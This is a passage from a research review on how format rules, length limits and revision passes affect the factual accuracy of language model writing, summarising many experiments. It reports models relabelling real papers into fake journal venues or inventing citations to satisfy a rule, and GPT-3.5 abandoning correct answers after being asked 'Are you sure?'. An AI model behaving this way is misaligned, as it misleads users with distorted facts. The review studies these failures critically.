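The draft raised α for all six models, but the size of the rise didn't predict the gain in accuracy. For Llama 3.2 1B, average α rose from 0.46 to 0.82 and accuracy rose by 6 points. For Qwen2.5 3B, α rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, but accuracy rose by 11 points. Across individual drafts, though, higher α was correlated with more right answers (0.71). A draft that reaches a clear answer might raise both α and accuracy.

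A simpler explanation is that the draft gives the model room to work out the problem. When Reddy and colleagues limited Llama 3.1 8B to 256 tokens of draft on competition maths, it scored 29.2%, barely above the 28.6% it got with no draft. With 2,048 tokens, it scored 35.0%. Drafting first also had less of an advantage over answering directly when both methods got the same total number of tokens. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the advantage shrank from 23 points to 3, although the draft and the final answer then had only 300 tokens each.

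### What the second pass loses

Reddy and colleagues also separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. These are their results on the competition maths problems:

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced | Draft, then enforced JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
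| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. This contradicts Lee and colleagues, who attributed most of the loss to the prompt. The two teams used different models and JSON formats, and scoring methods may also have affected the results. Lee and colleagues noticed that automatic matching missed correct answers surrounded by format markup, which made the loss look larger than it was, so they had an AI judge compare the maths answers.

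A third result differs from both. In *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) found that enforcing JSON raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school maths from 51.8% to 75.7%. When the prompt only asked for the format, just 65% of answers followed it, so enforcement probably allowed many answers to count as correct that would otherwise have been marked wrong. The decoder's share of the loss seems to depend on the setup.

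Writing a draft before enforcing JSON (the last column of the table) scores better than enforcing JSON without a draft, but for every model it scores worse than simply asking for JSON. The scores for simply asking count right answers even if the JSON is broken, so a program that needs valid JSON still gains from the draft. For text that people will read, where a missing bracket matters less, these results give no reason to add a second, strictly enforced pass.

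The second pass also spoiled answers that were already right, though it should have converted them without changing them. In the four models Reddy and colleagues checked, between 73% and 84% of right drafts led to a right final answer, and at most 3.3% of wrong drafts did. In the formula from the first section, p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c, d was therefore between 0.16 and 0.27 and c was close to zero. For Qwen2.5 7B, the formula gives a final accuracy of 54%, close to the measured 52.8%. These results come from small models giving single answers to maths problems. Tam and colleagues found much smaller losses when their models converted plain-language answers.

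Reddy and colleagues also tested drafting on prose, in the experiment closest to the plan–draft–rewrite pipeline. The model either wrote a summary of at most 256 tokens directly, or wrote a full answer and then compressed it. An AI judge preferred the two-step summary in roughly 80% of comparisons on each of three criteria: overall quality, coverage and faithfulness. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the judge was given only the prompt and the two summaries, without sources to check them against.

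### Formats that leave room to reason

A long prompt can lower accuracy by itself, and format instructions are often long. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, controlled for this with three prompts. The first briefly asked the model to think step by step. The second asked in detail for an explanation of the problem, the known values, an approach and checked steps, all in ordinary prose. The third asked for the same elements in JSON. These are the scores on the hardest problems from a set of competition maths:

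| Model | Brief prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Longer instructions explain only part of the loss for the two weaker models. On easy school maths, JSON changed the accuracy of every model tested by 4 points or less.

Haiku's 36-point loss is surprising, because Lee and colleagues found no format tax for the same model. Their JSON had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, while Fan's required many more fields. Haiku often reached the token limit before finishing Fan's format. GPT-4o-mini's 28-point loss remained with four times the limit and no unfinished answers, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.

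Room for reasoning seems to matter more than JSON's punctuation. In a separate run on the same problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode with no required fields and 34% with Fan's detailed JSON. When Fan forced it to answer by filling in a function's arguments, it skipped the visible reasoning and scored 10%.

When Fan had models reason freely and then convert the result to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. Haiku still scored 7 points lower than it did in free text.

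Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's spare capacity, so a format does harm when the task is already near the model's limit. This fits the contrast between easy and hard problems, but capacity is difficult to measure independently. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate with the brief prompt, yet only Haiku's accuracy fell with JSON. Even a much stronger model may lose a little accuracy. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

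Fan's most relevant result for factual writing comes from 300 multiple-choice questions in law, physics and philosophy. Answering in JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 19.3 points and GPT-4o's by 10.7, but raised Sonnet's by 1.3 and Haiku's by 2.3. The older GPT-4o models may have lost access to some knowledge as well as some reasoning, although the two are hard to separate because many of the questions need both. The test was run only once, and a multiple-choice answer is much easier to score than an article full of claims.

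### Separating the tasks in one call

A second call uses extra tokens and can introduce errors. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the second call with a method called In-Writing. The model reasons in ordinary text, and when it is about to end its response, the software switches on constrained decoding and makes the model add the answer in JSON. In another version, an opening brace could also trigger the switch. This sometimes cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on school maths was more than 30% lower.

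With Llama 3 8B on those maths problems, In-Writing scored 77.9%, compared with 74.7% for a separate conversion call, 66.2% for plain text and 48.9% for constrained decoding from the start. But the plain-text and In-Writing responses contained identical reasoning, so In-Writing's gain over plain text came entirely from extracting the answer. On another task, which involves tracking people as they swap partners or objects, extraction alone raised the score from 1.0% to 39.2%. In plain text, the model might end with the name "Helga" when the scoring required the letter of the matching option.

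In-Writing keeps the free text and adds a short answer in the required format. For a museum panel, the rules apply to the whole text, so the model would have to write the panel a second time at the end of its response. This would be a two-pass method in a single call, with the same risk that the second version changes a claim.

Deng and colleagues' DECO-G instead gives the language model no format instructions. A separate, much simpler statistical model estimates how likely each next token is to lead to a text in the required format. The software multiplies these estimates by the language model's probabilities and picks the next token from the result. The first draft is therefore already in the right format, so it needs no later rewrite that could alter its claims.

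On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.3% with the format instructions in the prompt and 85.2% with DECO-G. The required format was only the phrase "The final answer is", so 82.3% is a fairer baseline than the 51.8% the model scored with a JSON prompt. Even the smaller gain may come from following the format more reliably, because 3.7% of the prompted answers broke it and none of DECO-G's did. Deng and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy with no format request.

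They also had models read news articles and identify who or what played each role in an event, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. On the score that required both the right words and the right role, DECO-G beat the best alternative by about one point with one model, tied it with another and scored slightly lower with the third. Like constrained decoding, DECO-G works only for rules that software can express as patterns of tokens.

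### Banned words and shorter answers

Rules about wording can affect prose more directly. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", with and without a ban. They tested eight bans, including ones on commas, lists, the word "the" and linking words like "however".

The bans made answers much shorter. Without commas, Llama 3.1 8B's average response fell from 685 tokens to 297. An AI judge compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and scored how comprehensive they were. Across all the bans, the score fell by 14% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama and 40% for Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o-mini's score, given by a different judge, fell by 31%. Banning "the" harmed Llama's answers nearly as much as banning commas, so the effect isn't limited to punctuation.

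Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues then had three models write an answer freely and rewrite it under a ban. The table shows the length of the final text as a share of the unrestricted answer's length.

| Ban | Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | Single-pass | 51% | 9% | 46% |
| Commas | Two-pass | 100% | 40% | 86% |
| "The" | Single-pass | 46% | 16% | 57% |
| "The" | Two-pass | 92% | 79% | 95% |
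| Both bans, average | Single-pass | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| Both bans, average | Two-pass | 96% | 59% | 91% |

The test used only ten prompts and two bans. It measured length rather than accuracy, and a rewrite can be as long as the draft and still change its claims. The second call told the model to stay comprehensive, which the single-pass prompt didn't, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. The rewrite also sometimes failed badly, cutting some of Qwen's comma-free answers to between zero and four words.

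Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the shortening a planning failure. They think the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant also teaches it a few standard ways to build a full answer, such as using headings and lists, and that the model switches to a brief reply when these are banned. Versions of the models without that training showed much smaller and less consistent effects. The first few words also differed sharply between restricted and unrestricted answers, as this explanation would predict.

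Their other evidence for a planning failure is weaker. They could predict a response's length from the model's internal state before it wrote anything, with R² between 0.51 and 0.93 (1 is a perfect prediction). But the data mixed prompts with and without bans, so a predictor that only detected the ban would do well on any model that shortened its answers under a ban, and best on the model that shortened them most. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had planned what its answer would say.

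Shortening an answer mainly hurts factuality by reducing coverage. An answer half as long probably contains fewer true claims, but the share of its claims that are true may not fall. That share could even rise, since Zhao and colleagues found that shorter biographies were more accurate. Writing a free draft first could restore the missing facts, but it could also add some false claims that the shorter answer had avoided.

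Scoring answers one at a time can miss this kind of loss. When an AI judge scored each of Llama's answers separately, quality fell by an average of 3.5% under the bans. When the same judge saw the restricted and unrestricted answers together, comprehensiveness fell by 23.4%. The ban on lists showed no loss in the separate scores but a 12.9% loss in the comparison. A judge can take a short answer as complete until it sees a fuller one. However, the two methods measured slightly different qualities, and the comparison could overstate the loss if the judge treats length as a sign of content. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured this gap only on Llama.

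They conclude from GPT-4o-mini's results that closed models are robust to format rules but not to wording rules. The model's age may explain the results better. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Fan found that it also does much worse when it has to answer in JSON. The closed models that were robust to format rules in Lee and colleagues' tests were newer, and none of these studies tested them with the word bans.

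### When hidden reasoning serves as the draft

A model that reasons in a hidden trace before it answers may not need a separate free draft. Lee and colleagues' results support this for problems with one short answer. Fewer than 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned the format, and the amount of reasoning depended much more on the question than on the format. The models seem to have solved the problem first and then simply copied the answer into the right field. Hidden reasoning improved results in 22 of 24 maths comparisons and worsened them in none. The results on logic puzzles were less clear, with 13 improvements and 8 losses.

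Hidden reasoning didn't have the same effect on writing. Asking for LaTeX lowered GPT-5 nano's writing score by 4.8 points without hidden reasoning and by 7.9 with it. The two-pass method reduced these losses to 1.5 and 1.1 points. Hidden reasoning still raised the score for formatted text from 56.9% to 63.2%, but it raised the score for free text more. This is likely because a reasoning trace for a writing task contains notes and decisions instead of a finished text, so the model still has to compose most of its sentences while following the format.

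Reddy and colleagues argue that the draft needs its own call. They tested a small reasoning model that scored 63.2% on competition maths when it could answer in any format. The score fell to 51.2% when they enforced a format after the model's hidden reasoning, but was 62.6% when a separate second call applied the format. But a different model made that second call, which may explain the better result. In-Writing also enforces a format after free reasoning, and it worked well without a separate call.

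Whether the trace already contains the claims that will appear in the final text matters more. It usually does when the answer is a single date or calculation, but for a longer text, the model may list some of the facts in its trace and choose the rest while it writes under the rules. The model also knows the rules while it reasons, and the next section describes reasoning models that distort facts to obey one. For the smallpox panel, the trace could serve as a draft if the model settles every fact in it before starting to avoid the word "virus". If the model settles only the topics and their order, the trace is closer to an outline.

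## Length limits and requests the facts cannot satisfy

A length limit forces the smallpox panel to say less, but everything in it can still be true. The second premise holds for length limits if they reduce accuracy by more than the shortage of words explains. A request for "three smallpox outbreaks of the 1990s" cannot be met accurately at any length, because there were none. The danger is that a model will change the facts to fit the request.

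### Short answers to misleading questions

The main evidence that brevity makes models less truthful comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the AI-testing company Giskard that tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. For one part of the benchmark, the researchers turned misleading forum posts and stories from satirical sites such as The Onion into serious-sounding questions. One question was which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. In a typical failing answer, the model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.

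Three AI judges voted on each answer. When a question rested on an invented event, an answer passed if it denied the event, claimed not to know of it, or made clear that the reply was satire. When the question was reasonable and only the satirical answer was false, any other answer passed, even a wrong one. The score therefore measures the share of answers that avoid repeating a particular falsehood, not factual precision.

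The researchers compared neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with requests to answer "in a concise manner", "in a few words" or "briefly". None of the requests specified a number of words. Each model answered about 430 prompts with neutral instructions and 446 with concise ones. Scores showed a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 17 models, and the largest fall was about 20 points. PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* cites Giskard's chart, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84% with neutral instructions and 64% with concise ones. GPT-4o fell from 74% to 63%.

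The six models without a significant difference included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. A later version of DeepSeek V3 did show a significant difference, so the effect is hard to predict from a model's maker or age.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that the cause is that correcting a false premise usually takes more words than accepting it. A model that has to be brief must therefore either give a short false answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question.

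This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges would have passed "I know of no such plan", which is only six words long. Perhaps a request for a few words suggests that the user wants a name or a number, and "Italy" looks more like the expected answer than a denial does. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by keeping the same limit and telling the model that it may reject the question.

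A draft with no length limit might help in either case, because the model could reject the premise at length and then cut the rejection down to a sentence. But it can't help when the model accepts the premise even without a limit, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in about 16% of its answers to neutral prompts and GPT-4o in about 26%. The draft would then contain the false story, and a faithful rewrite would keep it.

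*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, or from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that a user stated openly, but no better when the question took the falsehood for granted. The paper doesn't report results for concise instructions separately, so it doesn't show whether brevity still makes hallucination worse. The newest of these models are now a year old.

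### Short answers to ordinary questions

When a question has no false premise, shorter answers are often more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found this for GPT-4o's biographies and, to a smaller degree, for 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. For those other subjects, precision was 98.1% at 100 words and 96.9% at 500. A short text about a real subject can include only the facts the model is most likely to get right. For Phare's questions there may be no such facts, in which case an accurate answer has to deny the premise.

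*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models with at most 12 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions one at a time, in one sentence each, and then answered the same questions in longer queries that combined five on one topic. Almost all the models were more accurate when the questions were separate. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. A long free draft might therefore contain errors that the model would have avoided in a short reply, although larger models may do better.

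*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from brevity. Large models scored 40.2% on 115 benchmark problems, and their accuracy rose by 26.3 points when they had to keep their answers under 50 words for maths or 10 for reading comprehension. But Hakim had chosen these problems from a set of 1,485 because small models did better on them than large ones. Many other changes to the prompt might also improve large models' results on problems chosen this way, so the gain is weak evidence about brevity in general.

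Faithfulness scores can also make short answers look better than they are. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used 50 questions to compare answers of one short sentence with detailed answers based on the same retrieved text. The short answers scored 0.179 higher on average, but after a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher, at 0.824 to 0.714. The adjusted figures are hard to interpret because the instructions were meant to change only length. Still, a checker has fewer chances to find an unsupported claim in an answer that makes fewer claims.

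These results raise a problem for the pipeline that is separate from drift. If a model writes a 500-word biography and then cuts claims at random, the short version will keep the precision of the long one, about 90.5% in Zhao and colleagues' test. Biographies written directly at 100 words had a precision of 94.5%. To match that, the model would have to cut selectively, so that a false claim was only about 55% as likely as a true one to survive.

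Models can learn to shorten their answers by dropping mostly incorrect claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trains a model by rewarding it for agreement with retrieved documents. After training, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of claims that were correct therefore rose from about 29% to 63%. However, this result came from training for accuracy, and a prompt that only asks for 100 words does nothing comparable to make a model drop doubtful claims.

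No published experiment seems to test directly whether a model is more accurate when it drafts freely and then shortens the draft than when it writes a short answer in one pass. Reddy and colleagues came closest by comparing summaries, but they didn't check the summaries against any source.

### Planning a word budget

A plan could reduce the damage from a length limit by reserving space for the most important facts. For the smallpox panel, it might allow 30 words for the disease, 60 for the vaccination campaign and 30 for the last cases.

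Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025), in *Plan-and-Write*, tested two prompts based loosely on this idea. In one, they told the model to number every word as it wrote, up to the target length, and then put the same words into a paragraph. In the other, they told it to identify the key points and then expand them to that length while counting. Six models summarised one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, at eight lengths from 20 to 5,000 words.

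Counting helped some models keep to the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the target by 8.8% on average with the numbering prompt, compared with 14.1% with the better of two plain prompts. Llama 3.1 70B did best with a plain prompt, missing by 2.7%, and Mistral Large also did better without counting. When the researchers asked for stories instead of summaries, a plain prompt worked better for five of the six models.

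An AI judge also compared the summaries with the letter, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | Correctness | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, first wording | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Plain, second wording | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Number every word | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Key points, then expand | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Both planning prompts scored higher for completeness, which is close to coverage, but neither improved correctness. All three scores measure agreement with one letter, and the researchers didn't check any claims against outside facts. The prompt that numbers words is only a weak form of budgeting, since it counts the total without assigning words to particular facts. The experiment gives some reason to plan a short summary, but no evidence that planning makes a closed-book text more accurate.

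### Journal articles in a conference field

Much of the best-known research in computer science appears at conferences rather than in journals. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, used this to set models a rule they would struggle to obey. The prompt asked for ten "famous peer-reviewed journal articles" on each of 25 topics, including diffusion models and retrieval-augmented generation. The models had to work from memory and return the references as JSON, with every field filled in, including volume, number and pages, and no explanation added.

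Niimi ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off and at a medium setting. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't allow users to switch reasoning off completely, so Niimi compared its minimal and high settings. Twenty students looked up the resulting references on Google Scholar. Niimi then counted real papers that broke the journal rule, real papers with details altered to look like journal articles, and papers that didn't exist. These are the shares of the 250 references in each condition, with the last row found by subtraction:

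| Reference | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but breaks the rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real, but altered to fit | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(One of Niimi's tables prints 8.8% for GPT-5.2's inventions without reasoning, but the count of 20 references out of 250 gives 8.0%.)

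With reasoning, both models broke the rule much less often and altered about twice as many papers to fit it. Both also invented more papers, though GPT-5.2's increase, from 20 to 27, could be due to chance. One altered reference was to Autoformer, a well-known forecasting paper from the NeurIPS conference. The model gave the right authors and an almost exact title, but placed the paper in an IEEE journal with a made-up volume and page range. Of the 57 papers the two models invented with reasoning, 25 were surveys, perhaps because a title such as "a comprehensive review" sounds plausible for any topic.

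An altered reference is harder to catch than a broken rule. If the journal field contains the name of a conference, anyone reading the list can see the problem. But a reader who searches for the altered Autoformer reference will find that the paper exists and may not check where it was published.

The results only partly support Niimi's conclusion that models without reasoning stay accurate while breaking the rule, and that reasoning leads models to distort what they know. In a separate count that ignored the journal rule, GPT-5.2 got every detail right in 140 of 250 references without reasoning and in 166 with it, while Gemini's number fell from 158 to 123. The rule was also difficult but not impossible to follow, since the reasoning models found many references with none of the three errors (last row of the table).

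This isn't a direct test of the second premise either. Every prompt included the journal rule, so Niimi compared levels of reasoning, not writing with and without the rule. Niimi also didn't examine the reasoning traces, so it is unclear whether the models noticed the conflict before they altered a reference.

### The bibliography in two passes

Nobody seems to have run Niimi's task through a plan–draft–rewrite pipeline, but its likely effects are easy to work through. Suppose the first call asks for ten influential papers on forecasting with transformers, and where each one appeared, without mentioning journals. The draft lists ten real papers, three from journals and seven from conferences. The last call then asks for ten journal articles, and the model has four ways to respond:

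| Change to the seven conference papers | References in the final list | Correct references |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel them as journal articles | 10 | 3 |
| Replace them with journal articles from memory | 10 | 3, plus any replacements that are real |
| Delete them | 3 | 3 |
| Delete them and report the shortfall | 3, with a note | 3 |

Adding the note is the only option that lets the reader know what happened. Relabelling the papers repeats the error Niimi observed, but in the rewrite instead of the draft. Replacing them adds claims in a step that shouldn't add any, and some of the new papers may not exist. Deleting them keeps the list accurate but leaves fewer than the ten requested, and a reader might conclude that the field has only three relevant journal articles.

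Separating the stages makes relabelling much easier to detect. A simple program can match titles between the draft and the final list and flag Autoformer because its venue has changed from NeurIPS to an IEEE journal. With single-pass writing there is no earlier version to compare, so someone has to look up every reference. But the comparison doesn't show which version is right. Some conference papers later appear in journals, so a changed venue could be a correction. The program also won't flag an invented paper that appears unchanged in both the draft and the final list.

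Leaving the "journal articles only" rule out of the first call also has a drawback. Without it, a model will probably list the most famous papers, which are mostly from conferences, and miss journal articles it could have listed. In Niimi's experiment, the reasoning models had the rule from the start and found far more references that avoided all three errors. The rule determines which facts are relevant, so it belongs in the plan and the draft, while the JSON format can wait for the last call. Likewise, the prompt for a museum panel about smallpox in Africa needs to name the continent before the model chooses its facts, but the word limit can come later.

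Niimi recommends letting models say "I don't know", or giving them a set response for requests they can't meet, but didn't test either. For the bibliography, the last call could include the instruction "If fewer than ten references qualify, return only those and state how many are missing." Niimi's output format would also need a field for that statement. A model with this option might stop too early, so a fair test would count the real journal articles it failed to list as well as the false references it avoided. If only three articles qualify, the user still has to accept a shorter list or loosen the criteria.

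## Revising a draft to correct its facts

If the free draft for the smallpox panel wrongly dates the last natural case to 1975, the model should fix the year during corrective revision, not during the constraint rewrite. The third premise is that models can find and fix such errors. But a model can also introduce errors by changing correct claims, so corrective revision only helps if it fixes more claims than it spoils.

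### The break-even rule

If a draft has precision p, and revision corrects a share c of its false claims and spoils a share d of its true ones, the first section's formula gives the revised text a precision of p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c. Revision therefore changes precision by (1 − p)c − pd, and raises it only if (1 − p)c > pd.

Suppose 90 of a draft's 100 claims are true and the revision pass makes 2% of those false, or 1.8 claims. The other ten claims are false, so the pass has to correct more than 18% of them (c > 0.18) for the revised text to be more accurate than the draft.

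Revision has to meet a much stricter condition to raise a draft's precision as drafts improve. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the condition as c > d × p/(1 − p), where p is the draft's precision, c is the share of false claims corrected, and d is the share of true claims spoiled. The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 at a precision of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, a revision that spoils more than one true claim in 19 lowers precision even if it corrects every false one.

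In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for open models that revised short answers without new evidence. The reading questions in the table have yes/no answers.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (d) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
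| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had so many more right answers to begin with.

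Repeating the revision doesn't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the rate of correcting errors (c) and the rate of introducing them (d) as constant from round to round. Precision then moves towards c/(c + d), whatever the draft's precision was. With the rates of Llama 3.1 70B, the limit is about 87%, which is below the model's starting accuracy.

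The correction rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer errors but the remaining ones are harder to fix. On reasoning problems, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A slip is easier to catch on a careful second look than a wrong approach. In factual writing, the errors that are hard to fix are presumably false claims that a model has learned as true.

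The rule leaves out claims that the pass adds or deletes, although either can change precision. In a purely stylistic rewrite, c is close to zero, so any true claim the rewrite makes false is a net loss. The next section covers how often stylistic rewrites make true claims false.

### Asking the model to think again

The simplest way to prompt a model to correct its answer is to question it. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and then asked, "Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after one round and stayed low over further rounds. In one case, the model correctly answered that Canada is independent of the UK, then apologised and chose an option stating that Canada is part of the UK.

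Every reply to "Are you sure?" began with an apology, and Krishna and colleagues suspected that this pushed the model into changing its answer. They tried two prompts that didn't hint at a mistake. When they repeated the question, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten rounds. When they also asked for relevant facts, it rose from 68.7% to 73.7%. The model still apologized in 44% of its replies to the repeated question, but never when asked for facts. The gains were nearly equal, so the apology probably doesn't fully explain why the model changed its answers. The experiment covers one model from 2023.

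Stronger models of the period also lost accuracy. Reitich reanalyses an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. It must have spoiled at least 8 right answers, and as many as 17 if it also corrected all 9 wrong ones. In another run, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to let GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers. It corrected 4 of the 9, so it could fix some errors when it didn't have to find them itself.

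In Zhang's tests, the effect of revision varied with the task and the wording of the request. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on problems about cause and correlation. On the reading questions, all five wordings lowered accuracy on average. A neutral wording lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch answers spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also describes a trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones when researchers change the prompt.

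According to the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), the value of a revision depends on what new information the model has when it revises. This helps explain why maths is a misleading guide to factual writing. A model can check a sum by working it out again, which produces new evidence about the answer. But it can't work out someone's birthday, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out, so trying again doesn't supply a date missing from its memory.

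### Separate questions about the same facts

A model may still remember a fact that it failed to use in the draft. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tries to recover such facts with direct questions. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would check the claims.
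3. It answers the questions, ideally without the draft in its prompt.
4. It writes a revised version that takes the answers into account.

For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York might include Hillary Clinton. Asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it answers Chicago and then leaves her out of the revised list. Llama 65B, the model in the main experiments, got only about 17% of the names right in such lists but answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly.

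Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model planned and answered them in a single prompt that also contained the draft, so it could easily repeat the draft's mistakes. In the separate version, each question had its own prompt without the draft. A further version added a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft and noted any contradiction before revising. These are the results for biographies, with precision measured against Wikipedia:

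| Method | Precision | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint answers | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Separate answers | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate answers, then comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added about 3 points over joint answering, and the explicit comparison added almost 8 more. Much of the total gain came from deleting claims. Multiplying the columns suggests that true claims per biography fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8, while false ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

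The loss of correct answers is clearer in the list tasks. On questions built from Wikidata, a public database, a version that answered all the checking questions together, without the draft, raised precision from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. On closed-book questions with several short answers, a combined score for precision and coverage rose from 0.39 to 0.46 when the model answered the checking questions together, and to 0.48 when it answered them separately.

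These are early results. About 44% of the claims in Llama 65B's biographies were wrong, so there was a lot to correct. The break-even point is much higher for a current model whose drafts are already at least 90% accurate, and its separate answers still come from the same memory as the draft.

### Checking by reasoning alone

*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) replaces separate questions with a longer process of reasoning. The model plans how to check a text, carries out the plan step by step, and decides whether the text contains false or unsupported content. If it does, the model revises the text using the reasoning it has just written. The model consults no outside source, and it works on answers from existing test sets rather than its own drafts.

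With GPT-3.5, the method removed 72.5% of the false answers on a question-answering test, compared with 20.5% when the model only looked for errors and revised. But only 25.5% of the false answers became acceptable ones. Fewer became acceptable because removing a false answer is easier than finding the correct one. A model can replace a wrong name with a vague phrase, or with another wrong name that the checker misses. Both measurements are somewhat uncertain, since GPT-4o-mini judged whether false content remained, and a revision counted as acceptable if its wording was similar enough to a reference answer.

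For summaries, where the model has the source document in its prompt, the figures were almost equal (59.5% and 59.0%). Once the model has found an error, it can take the right information from the document. However, a summary with one corrected detail also passes a similarity test more easily than a short answer does.

Both figures concern false answers, so they don't show how often the method would damage a correct one. The detection results give a rough idea. On the question-answering test, which had 200 false answers and 200 correct ones, Zhao and Zhang report an accuracy of 66.5% and an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 67.8%. These scores imply that GPT-3.5 caught about 141 of the false answers but also flagged about 75 of the correct ones. A reviser that acted on every flag would have put more than a third of the correct answers at risk.

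Zhao and Zhang repeated the detection test with background information in the prompt, and accuracy rose to 82.3%. By the same calculation, the model now caught about 146 false answers and flagged only about 17 correct ones. The background information mainly led the model to flag fewer correct answers, which matters more as drafts get better. It hardly improved the model's ability to spot errors.

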